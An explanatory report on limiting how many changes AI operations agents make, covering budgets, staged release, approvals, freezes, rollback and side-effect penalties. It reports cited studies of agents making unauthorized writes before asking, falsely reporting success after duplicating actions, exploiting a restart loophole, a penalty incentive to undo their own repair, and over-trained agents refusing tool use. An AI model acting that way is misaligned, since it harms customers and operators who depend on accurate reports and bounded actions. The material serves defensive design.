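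Malhotra makes the same distinction between mistakes that show at once and mistakes that stay hidden. Malhotra's team maintains a system that can skip unreliable software tests. If an agent wrongly turns a test back on, the test fails visibly and a person can skip it again, but if the agent wrongly skips a test, a bug may reach production with every check passing. So the team lets the agent turn tests on, but only the engineer on call is allowed to skip them. The lamp shop could similarly let its agent make an alarm more sensitive but not less, since an oversensitive alarm at worst wakes somebody unnecessarily.

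Some changes shouldn't have a weight, because a large enough budget would then allow them. Under Malhotra's "undo test", the system logs a change and lets it proceed if the agent can restore the previous state by itself and the possible damage is acceptable. Otherwise, someone else must approve the change, and the record must include the reason. A rollback of checkout would pass, but deleting another engineer's running job would not, because nobody can restore the job.

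Setting the weights by intuition is unreliable. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's old method of choosing which code changes to hold back, in which experts listed the most sensitive parts of the code. On past data, this method would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages, compared with about 27.3% if the changes had been chosen at random. A statistical model that held back the same number of changes would have caught 60.8%, using records such as whether earlier changes to the same files had caused outages.

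The size of a change is also a weak guide to its risk. Kurup and colleagues trained a model to recognize risky code changes. Using only measures of size, such as lines added and deleted, the model found 61% of the risky changes, and 54% of its warnings were correct. Using only measures of the code's structure and complexity raised those figures to 78% and 85%. Both studies concern code, so an operator would need to check whether their findings hold for restarts and settings.

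The agent should not set the weights itself, because underestimating a risk would give it a larger budget. Language models may also be poor at judging risk. When Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 some labeled examples and asked it directly which changes were risky, it found 78% of the risky ones, but only 16% of its warnings were correct. Current models may well do better.

### Dividing the budget among agents

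If the lamp shop runs three agents and gives each one 180 points, their changes are expected to use 64.8 minutes of error budget a month, which is one and a half times the budget for the entire service. The agents must instead share a total of 180 points. The shop could give each agent 40 points and keep 60 in reserve for an engineer to assign to whichever agent needs them.

An operator can also start each agent with a small share and increase it as the agent builds a track record. Meta does something similar with code, as *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes. Its RADAR system reviews proposed code changes and merges those it judges safe into the shared codebase, often without human review. Many of the changes come from an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are standard instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code.

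Each runbook has its own daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. To qualify for automatic approval, a runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people, and a minimum number of accepted changes. Runbooks with a strong record may add changes that a risk model ranks in the safest 50%, while others may add only the safest 20%. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. Approved runbook changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

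Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and the production incident rate was one-fiftieth that of other changes. RADAR selects changes that already look safe, so they should fail less often even if its review adds nothing. These figures therefore don't show that RADAR's caps or reviews prevented failures.

A 60-day record is also stronger evidence for an agent that makes many changes than for one that makes few. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule given earlier, an agent that makes ten changes a day without a failure for 60 days probably has a failure rate below 0.5%, while one that makes a single change a day could still have a rate of 5%. The operator should require a minimum number of changes as well as a minimum time, and restart the count when the agent gets a new model.

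### When the budget runs out

An agent that has spent its budget should stop changing the system and hand the incident and the evidence it has gathered to a person. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents that run networks and other computer systems. They would give agents separate budgets for time, tool use and the risk of a harmful change. They present the procedure as a template, and none of the studies they surveyed had tested all of it.

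Bilal and colleagues also note that an agent could keep producing the same plan indefinitely without executing it, because doing so may never use up a budget. The operator therefore needs a limit on retries as well.

An agent that has been stopped from making changes can still help with repairs by reading logs and proposing changes for an engineer to execute. If the service is failing, the engineer can open an emergency allowance like the one described earlier.

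The agent's budget should also shrink when other problems use up the error budget. If a hardware fault takes checkout down for 30 minutes early in the month, only 13.2 minutes remain. The agent's half is then 6.6 minutes, which allows 55 changes at the original failure rate. The shop should update the failure rate as well. If nine of the agent's 180 changes failed last month, the measured rate is 5%, and the agent's full monthly budget becomes 72 changes.

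A budget that resets on the first of each month can leave an agent with no points for the last two weeks, or with 180 points that somebody feels obliged to use. Counting the changes made in the past 30 days avoids the sudden reset. Treynor Sloss wants developers to use their error budget because the risks they take bring new features to users. An agent has no similar reason to make unnecessary repairs, so its change budget should be an upper limit that it doesn't need to reach.

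### Whether rollbacks should count

An agent that has used up its budget should still be able to correct its last mistake but, as with cooldowns, it shouldn't be able to make and undo the same change indefinitely. The operator can achieve both by not counting the undo against the budget, while still counting the change it reversed.

An agent caught in a loop would then lose a point in every cycle and eventually have to stop. Rollbacks that don't use points should still count toward the agent's total churn.

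This exemption should cover only the agent's own recent changes. Rolling the checkout service back to last week's release, for example, could remove a fix that somebody made on Tuesday, so it should count against the change budget like any other change with that level of risk.

### Bundling and staged release

A budget that counts changes gives an agent a reason to make fewer, larger ones. Suppose the agent packs ten edits into each of its 180 changes, and each edit has an independent 2% chance of causing a failure. Each change then has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of failing, so the shop should expect 33 failures a month instead of 3.6. At 6 minutes each, they would total about 198 minutes. Each failure would probably also take longer to repair, as with the large release discussed earlier.

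The operator can remove the incentive to bundle edits by counting each edit in a bundle against the change budget according to its own weight. Edits that must take effect together can still go out together, but they use as much of the budget as they would separately.

Staged release, like Facebook's canary tests, tries a change on a small part of the system first, which reduces the risk of both large and small changes. Suppose the lamp shop sends each change to 5% of its shoppers first, and its monitoring catches 90% of bad changes at that stage, within 6 minutes. The other 10% reach everyone and cost the usual 6 minutes. The average cost of a failure is then

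0.9 × 0.05 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.87 minutes

and the same 21.6 minutes allow about 1,240 changes. If the monitoring catches only half of the bad changes, the budget falls to about 340. Better monitoring therefore matters more here than a smaller first stage, because most of the remaining cost comes from failures that the first stage misses. The larger budget also takes no account of other costs of churn, such as staff time.

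Cloudflare adopted staged release for configuration after its two outages. It had already released software this way but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. In 2026 it introduced Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors network health and reverses the change automatically if something goes wrong. Teams can define any piece of configuration as a unit for Snapstone to handle, including data files and control flags like those involved in the outages.

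Cloudflare has also divided some of its systems into separate copies for different groups of customers. The Workers runtime, which runs customers' programs, has a copy that serves only customers on the free plan, who get new versions first. The least critical groups get updates sooner and more often than the most critical ones. Even with this staging, Cloudflare started the release process more than 50 times in one seven-day period, often with several releases spreading at once.

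Cloudflare says that the completed work would have prevented both outages, and that a faulty release of the Workers runtime would now affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system reversed it. This is plausible, but the company hasn't published failure rates from before and after the work. The method also shifts more of the risk to free customers, and it works only when failures show up quickly. A wrong price that nobody notices for two hours could pass through every stage, so agent changes that can fail unnoticed need longer stages or a more specific check.

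Staging can also delay an urgent repair. For some faults, Cloudflare has a faster protection that doesn't depend on a release: a system that receives configuration it can't read keeps using the last version that worked. The lamp shop could do the same with its routing rule, so that shoppers would be routed as before if the agent made an unreadable edit.

### Approval by a second person

A reviewer can catch mistakes that an agent keeps repeating, but reviewing 180 changes a month at five minutes each would take 15 hours. Reviewing only the 20 riskiest would take less than two.

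Meta's experience suggests that human reviewers can't easily keep up with the code AI produces. Adams and colleagues report that code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and that the lines of code in each change roughly doubled. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Meta built RADAR for this reason, and it leaves the riskier changes to human reviewers.

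Bilal and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a package containing the exact change, the checks already completed, the plan for releasing it in stages, the conditions for reversing it and links to the evidence. They caution that such a package doesn't guarantee a good decision. The approver needs separate credentials, because an approving agent that shares the proposing agent's access can't provide independent control.

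Approval must still work when the main system is down. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a large outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they need for repairs. It has built backup ways to authorize access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practiced using them in April 2026. If the lamp shop's engineer approves changes through a chat program that runs on the same cluster as checkout, an outage of that cluster may prevent the agent from getting permission to make repairs.

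### Do approval boards reduce failures?

Many companies send changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that made them. DORA's 2019 survey research found no evidence that more formal, external approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. It found that such approval slowed teams down, and its data supported the idea that this leads to larger, less frequent and riskier releases. A simple change budget creates the same incentive to bundle changes.

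DORA's researchers had reached a similar result a year earlier in their 2018 book, *Accelerate*. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book as reporting that external approval had no correlation with the rate of failed changes, and that teams using it took longer to deliver changes and restore service. The book concludes that external approval is worse than no approval process. The data don't justify that conclusion, because companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up an approval board, which could hide a real benefit.

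Forrester's survey in *The New Change Management* also found no link between sending every change to a board and a lower failure rate. But it found a strong correlation between effective change management in general and availability, and Forrester warns against reading DORA's work as an argument against having any process. The FCA likewise found that changes succeeded more often at firms with strong governance and risk management.

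In the FCA's review, boards also approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered. The regulator suggests that boards may coordinate changes more than they inspect them. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that boards are lenient, though, because teams that expect scrutiny may submit only well-prepared changes.

DORA recommends that colleagues review changes during development, with support from automated tests. This also satisfies rules against people approving their own work. None of this research tested approvals of an AI agent's changes, but it gives operators a reason to have someone who knows the service review a few risky changes and to avoid sending every restart to a committee.

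### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had started to require senior approval for changes made with AI. Amazon disputes this. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the newspaper reported four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, including six hours in which shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern going back months, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting.

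The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Other outlets, citing internal documents, reported a wider measure. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measure covered about 335 of the systems most important to shoppers for 90 days, and that Amazon intended it to add "controlled friction" to changes.

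Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. By its account, the incidents were unrelated, none involved code written by AI, and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident to user error and says its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports Amazon's denial that it introduced the requirement.

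It is unclear from public sources whether the rule existed, and there are no figures on what it achieved. As reported, it would require approval based on who made a change and whether AI helped, so it would cover a junior engineer's harmless edit but not a senior engineer's risky one. A senior reviewer might have recognized the outdated advice. But if the main problem was how far the error spread, as Amazon says, a staged release would have addressed it more directly, whoever made the change.

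### Freezes

A freeze is a period in which a company allows few changes or none, usually because a failure would be unusually costly or few engineers are at work. Prime Video, for example, stops deployments during major live sports broadcasts. If about 5% of its changes cause incidents, about 95% of the changes that a complete freeze blocks would not have caused one.

Kurup and colleagues want to replace the complete freeze with their risk model, which would send suspicious changes to a person. In their tests, the best version of the model found 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, it would flag about 4% of all changes. They tested it on past changes without separating earlier ones from later ones, so it may do worse on future changes. They had not yet tried it during a live event.

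Meta has used partial freezes in production. In the winter 2023 freeze, its model held back only 16% of code changes, and engineers got about a third of those through by explaining why the changes were needed. Mockus and colleagues report that 42% more changes went ahead than in the previous year's holiday period, while outages fell by 52%. Outages per change therefore fell by about two-thirds. The result is encouraging, but it covers only two winters, and Meta may have improved its systems in other ways in between.

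The operator can adjust how much a partial freeze blocks. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) used past data to estimate how many severe incidents Meta would catch at each of its three levels of blocking.

| Level | Changes held back | Severe incidents caught | Share caught ÷ share held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 |
| Medium impact on users | Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 2.8 |
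| High impact on users | Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 1.7 |

These figures are for the statistical model in use at the time. A language model trained on Meta's past incidents caught about 1.4 times as many incidents at the weekend level but only 1.05 times as many at the strictest level. Each stricter level catches more incidents but blocks more harmless changes for each incident caught, as the last column shows. A developer whose change is blocked can wait for the freeze to end or give a manager one of several standard reasons for an exception. Abreu and colleagues explain that Meta holds changes back at weekends because fewer engineers are available to deal with failures, which is also a good reason to give an agent a smaller change budget then.

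Freezes may cause a rush of changes afterwards. The UK's Ministry of Justice warns in its guidance that changes pile up during a freeze and that releasing them together is risky. The argument is reasonable, but the guidance isn't a study. CroCoder's *The Real Cost of Holiday Feature Freeze*, a consultancy's blog post, finds a rise in activity at the software company Sentry in the second half of January, after a holiday freeze. People returning from holiday could produce the same pattern. Mockus and colleagues describe the research on freezes as scant, so it remains uncertain how often a rush follows and how much harm it does.

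A freeze can be worthwhile even if a rush of changes follows it. Suppose the lamp shop postpones 100 changes until after Christmas. At a 2% failure rate, it avoids two failures in December. If the rush raises the rate to 3%, it has three failures in January instead. The freeze still reduces the total harm if a failure in December does more than one and a half times as much harm as one in January, which is likely for a shop that sells most of its lamps as presents.

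The operator must decide which kinds of change to freeze for an agent. If a freeze blocks new releases and rollbacks but allows restarts, an agent that finds a memory leak can't remove the faulty release. It may instead restart checkout eight times a day until January, in which case the freeze would increase churn. A better rule would block optional changes, such as resizing services to save money, and let an engineer approve a rollback. When the freeze ends, the agent should discard its postponed proposals and inspect the system again. Its budget should return in steps over several days so that it can't make a month's worth of changes on the first morning.

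## Designing the agent to make fewer changes

Rate limits and budgets block changes that an agent has already chosen to make. An operator can also design the agent to choose fewer changes, so that it reaches those limits less often. The easiest methods take a sentence of text or a few lines of code, and the hardest involve retraining the model.

### Written instructions

Most agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. The lamp shop could use this file to tell its agent to look for a shared cause first, as Malhotra's team did. This instruction works about 80% of the time.

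Suppose the shop has ten faults a month that each set off 40 alarms. The agent makes one change if it finds the shared cause and 40 if it handles each alarm separately. Without the instruction, it might make 400 changes a month. If it follows the instruction for eight of the ten faults, it makes 88 changes, one for each of those eight and 40 for each of the other two. That is a large improvement from a one-sentence instruction, but the worst incidents still involve 40 changes each. An enforced limit of 20 changes per incident would reduce the total to 48. Unlike a limit, though, an instruction can include the reason an action is risky.

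Stricter instructions also make an agent less useful. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The standing instructions told every model to ask about ambiguous requests, but in 38.8% of the runs with such a request, the model changed something before asking. The researchers then tested three models on 115 tasks with ambiguous requests or linked records, using a stricter rule that required them to stop and ask before any write that outsiders would see or whose target the user hadn't named. The rule cut the share of runs with an unauthorized write by 52% to 71%, leaving it between 5% and 12%, but task success fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Part of that loss may be because the test doesn't simulate a user who answers the question and lets the agent continue. These were office tasks, but Ji and colleagues found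 that agents given vague instructions also overstep in operations work.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models became more likely to repeat a failed call after seeing the record of its failure. Telling them not to repeat themselves didn't solve the problem, but intervening while they generated output did. An operator could instead have software refuse any call identical to one that has just failed. But the researchers warn that an agent that keeps trying new actions may do more damage than one that gets stuck, so it still needs a limit on attempts.

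### Dry runs and grouped alerts

A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stratus, the reliability agent that also appeared in the SREGym tests. Stratus is instructed to dry-run Kubernetes commands whenever it can.

A dry run can show that the system would reject a command or that a selection matches too many resources. If a clean-up would delete 200 workloads when the agent expected 20, software can stop it before it runs. But a dry run can't show whether a change will repair the fault or how the service will behave under real traffic.

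The agent also has to notice what the dry run shows. In the office tests, the researchers asked models to list their intended writes before making any. This lowered task success by only 1.7 to 6.9 points, but it clearly reduced unauthorized writes for just one of the three models. A program that compares the planned changes with fixed limits would probably be more reliable than a model checking its own list.

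The same comparison can identify writes that would change nothing. If the request timeout is already five seconds, setting it to five seconds again still uses a rate-limit token and may cause some deployment tools to restart the service. Software should therefore skip the write and tell the agent that the setting already had that value. If the agent expected the write to fix a fault, its diagnosis is probably wrong.

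When several alarms arrive together, the agent should look for a common cause before it changes anything. Stratus uses records of requests to map which services call which, because failures spread along those paths. If the lamp shop's catalogue, checkout and email services all fail, the map might show that all three depend on one customer database. The agent could then repair the database instead of making three separate repairs.

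Waiting two minutes to collect related alarms delays the first repair by two minutes. Wrongly grouping alarms from two faults may also leave one fault unrepaired for longer. And grouping doesn't ensure the repair is right, as Keep-agent's many misplaced changes in SRE-Marathon showed.

### Waiting before trying again

Many repairs take time to work. If a new copy of the checkout service needs 30 seconds to start and the agent checks after 10, the agent will detect the old symptom and may make a second change. The operator can prevent this by setting a cooldown for each kind of repair that is long enough for it to take effect.

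Waiting is harder when a command times out, because the agent doesn't know whether the command took effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs of tasks such as starting deployments and charging customers. When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect.

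Waiting longer before checking prevents duplicates only if the operator knows how long a request can take. In one experiment, every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds. Software that checked after 60 seconds completed the task without duplicates in 43% of runs, compared with 99% when it checked after 120 seconds. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour raised the rate to only 84%, and the average run took almost 50 minutes.

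An idempotency key works better. It is a unique label that the agent sends with a request and reuses in every retry, so that the service carries out the request only once. When Li made every service accept these keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of their first attempt or changed it when they retried, so software outside the model should attach the key.

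*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identity, the type and content of the action, and the period in which it happens. This is simple, but a retry in the next period would get a new key, and two agents requesting the same repair would get different keys.

Commands that specify the final result prevent much of this duplication. If an agent twice sets the number of checkout copies to six, there are still six, but if it twice adds two copies to the original four, there are eight. Operators should also check the change log for duplicates, because the agents in Li's tests reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

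### Undoing a failed repair

An agent's first repair often fails and may leave the system harder to fix. Stratus therefore treats each repair plan as a transaction of up to 20 commands and keeps the result only if the system is no worse than before. It measures this with a weighted score:

severity = *w*₁ × active alerts + *w*₂ × broken service targets + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

Stratus keeps the changes if the severity after the last command is no higher than at the start, and otherwise undoes them. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so Stratus keeps the result. In another, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, so Stratus restores the earlier state.

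Before each change, Stratus saves the state of the affected object. To undo a plan, it restores these saved states in reverse order. It blocks actions it can't undo or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one of its agents may write at a time, so they can't interfere with each other's repairs.

Chen and colleagues tested this design on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, using the model GPT-4o.

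| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 13.5 minutes |
| Make one attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 1.2 minutes |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 20.4 minutes |

Retrying helped very little unless Stratus first removed the effects of the failed attempt. The difference is large, but the test used only 13 problems and an old model, so it doesn't reliably estimate the gain for a current agent. Stratus also did well on ITBench, but mostly through the restart loophole described earlier. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence for practices like this rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

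Each undo is also a change. Stratus allows up to nine retries, and it used at least five on more than 30% of the problems. If each plan makes three changes and the agent undoes five plans before the sixth works, it makes 5 × (3 + 3) + 3 = 33 changes, for a net change of at most three. Under the budget rule described earlier, only the 18 changes that aren't undos would count against the change budget, but all 33 count as churn. If Stratus reached its limits of ten plans and 20 writes per plan, and undid nine of the plans, it would make 380 changes.

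The no-regression rule also keeps a plan that leaves the severity unchanged, so useless changes can accumulate. An operator who wants less churn could require each plan to lower the severity. Stratus measures severity when the plan ends, which is too early to detect a slow memory leak or a wrong price that nobody notices for two hours.

The rule also doesn't protect customers while a plan is running. In the example with the faulty version, customers experience the rise to 30 before Stratus restores the earlier state. The rule that only one agent may write at a time doesn't apply to engineers, so an undo could erase a repair that an engineer made in the meantime.

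### Effects that a rollback can't reverse

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves restorable versions of an agent's environment. The system copies the files and running programs in the agent's isolated workspace. For an external service, it records a compensating action, an operation that reverses an earlier one. For example, it saves the old rows before a database update and then records which rows the update touched. A rollback can then restore the old values and delete any new rows.

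Planarian rejects external requests that it can't reverse. The prototype can reverse changes only in SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. When the researchers replayed recorded sessions, saving and restoring states made the tasks take 1% to 3% longer, so the slowdown is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Some effects persist after a perfect rollback. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classifies a tool as destructive if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Li likewise counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The table gives examples from the lamp shop.

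| Agent's action | What a rollback can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a wrong price | The correct price | Orders that customers placed at the wrong price |
| Restarts checkout | Nothing, since no setting changed | Dropped connections and lost evidence from memory |
| Deletes a database that has no backup | An empty database | The loss of the data |
| Emails customers about an outage | Nothing | Messages that customers have read |

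If a repair needs an irreversible action, the agent should complete the reversible steps, check their results, and then ask a person to approve the action before taking it.

The agent could also compare several repairs on a copy of the system and apply only the best one to production. Planarian can create separate copies of the agent's workspace, but it can copy an external service only if the service supports it. In a test on the video game Mario, an agent that could return to saved states scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. This is weak evidence about repairs in production, where changes can affect real customers.

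After a rollback, the agent's conversation history still describes changes that no longer exist, so Planarian tells the agent which state it has restored and what happened in earlier attempts. This should help an agent avoid repeating a failed repair, but it might make small models more likely to repeat one. *Feedback That Backfires* found this effect with records of failed calls.

### A cost for each change

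An operator can also make the agent take the number of changes into account when it compares plans. The agent chooses the plan with the highest score:

score = value of success × chance of success − λ × number of changes

λ (lambda) is the penalty for each change. Suppose a successful repair is worth 100 points and doing nothing scores zero. One plan makes a single change and works 60% of the time, while another makes 30 changes and works 70% of the time.

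| λ | One change, 60% chance | 30 changes, 70% chance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 changes |
| 0.2 | 59.8 | 64 | 30 changes |
| 0.6 | 59.4 | 52 | One change |
| 5 | 55 | −80 | One change |
| 61 | −1 | −1,760 | Do nothing |

The two repairs score the same when 60 − λ = 70 − 30λ, which gives λ = 10 ÷ 29, or about 0.345. Above that value, the single change is better. Doing nothing is best only when λ is above 60. But if 30% of such faults clear up by themselves, doing nothing is worth 30 points and is better than the single change when λ is above 30.

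The operator can base λ on the harm changes cause. The earlier change budget assumed an average loss of 0.12 minutes per change. If a successful repair prevents 20 minutes of failure, each minute equals five points and λ is 0.6, so the agent should make the single change. If the repair prevents an hour of failure, λ is 0.2 and the 30-change plan is better. A longer outage therefore justifies more changes. The operator can also replace the number of changes with their total risk weight, so that a restart counts for less than a new routing rule.

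The agent can also try the small repair first and use the large one only if the small one fails. If their chances of success are independent, this works 88% of the time. It makes an average of 1 + 0.4 × 31 + 0.12 × 30 = 17 changes, including those that undo failed repairs. With λ at 0.6, the score is about 78, well above the score for either repair alone. However, trying both takes longer, and the same wrong diagnosis could make both fail.

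The scores are reliable only if the estimated chances of success are accurate. At λ = 0.3, the 30-change plan wins by 61 to 59.7, but if its true chance of success is 65%, it scores only 56 and loses. The operator should estimate these chances from records of similar repairs rather than from the agent's confidence. Clean-up should count as part of the repair, as it does in the tests, so the agent should earn the full value only after cleaning up.

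### Where the idea came from

AI safety researchers proposed penalties for side effects before language models could operate infrastructure. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites 2016 work by Amodei and colleagues among the early proposals to penalize large or irreversible changes to an agent's surroundings. For an infrastructure agent, a simple penalty would count the settings that differ from a baseline, such as their values before the agent began. This measures net change, so an agent that switched a setting back and forth all day would incur no penalty if the setting ended at its baseline value.

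In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making other states harder to reach:

penalty = average over possible states of max(0, ease of reaching the state from the baseline − ease of reaching it now)

Relative reachability would heavily penalize an agent for deleting the only copy of the lamp shop's order database, because the agent could never restore it, but would barely penalize it for restarting checkout. It could therefore discourage an agent from destroying data, but it wouldn't do much to reduce the number of restarts.

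Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, considers how an action affects the agent's ability to achieve other goals:

penalty = average over other goals of |how well the agent could achieve the goal after acting − how well it could after doing nothing|

For the lamp shop, the other goals might include keeping the catalogue fast and finishing the nightly backup. The formula would penalize an agent that gave all the spare memory to checkout, because the agent could no longer do those jobs as well. It would also penalize an agent for giving itself administrator access, since it counts gains in ability as well as losses. The hope is that an action with little effect on many other goals will also have little effect on whatever the operator forgot to specify.

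These penalties can make an agent too reluctant to act. Moving the whole shop to another data center is a very large change, but it may be the right response when the first one fails. If λ is too high, the agent will leave the shop offline.

An agent may also undo its own useful work. Suppose it earns 100 points when checkout recovers, then loses points for every difference from what would have happened if it had done nothing. Without its repair, checkout would still be broken, so once it has earned the 100 points, it can reduce the penalty by reinstalling the faulty release. Comparing each new action with doing nothing from that moment removes this incentive, because the comparison starts from a working checkout. A penalty of λ for each executed change also helps, since reinstalling the faulty release would add another λ.

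*Calibrating Conservatism* builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts λ while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. That could help the lamp shop, where the best plan changes between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.6. No published test seems to compare an infrastructure agent's churn with and without a side-effect penalty. Several recent tests of language-model agents have instead varied the agents' instructions, tools or training.

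### Training for restraint

Kovalenko and Redchych trained small language models on simulated office tasks in which every tool had a label describing its effect. Software checked that a model asked before any destructive action, didn't repeat a write when that would create a duplicate, and read the current state before changing it. Training raised one model's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never used.

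Restraint carried over to new tools less well than efficiency did. A model that hadn't seen the effect labels learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names, and it often failed to ask when using new tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. So an operator who gives a trained agent a new command for deleting databases can't assume the agent will ask before using it.

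The models learned from examples of good behavior, and training them to avoid specific mistakes added nothing further. An infrastructure agent's training data should therefore include examples of small repairs that worked and of healthy systems that the agent left alone.

Training on too many examples of restraint can also make an agent useless. A small model trained on public data with too many refusals largely stopped calling tools, and its score on one standard test of tool use fell from 88.0 to 31.4. Filtering out the refusals raised the score to 84.8. After training an agent for restraint, an operator should repeat both the healthy-system test and the single-fault test, because only the single-fault test will detect an agent that has learned to do nothing.
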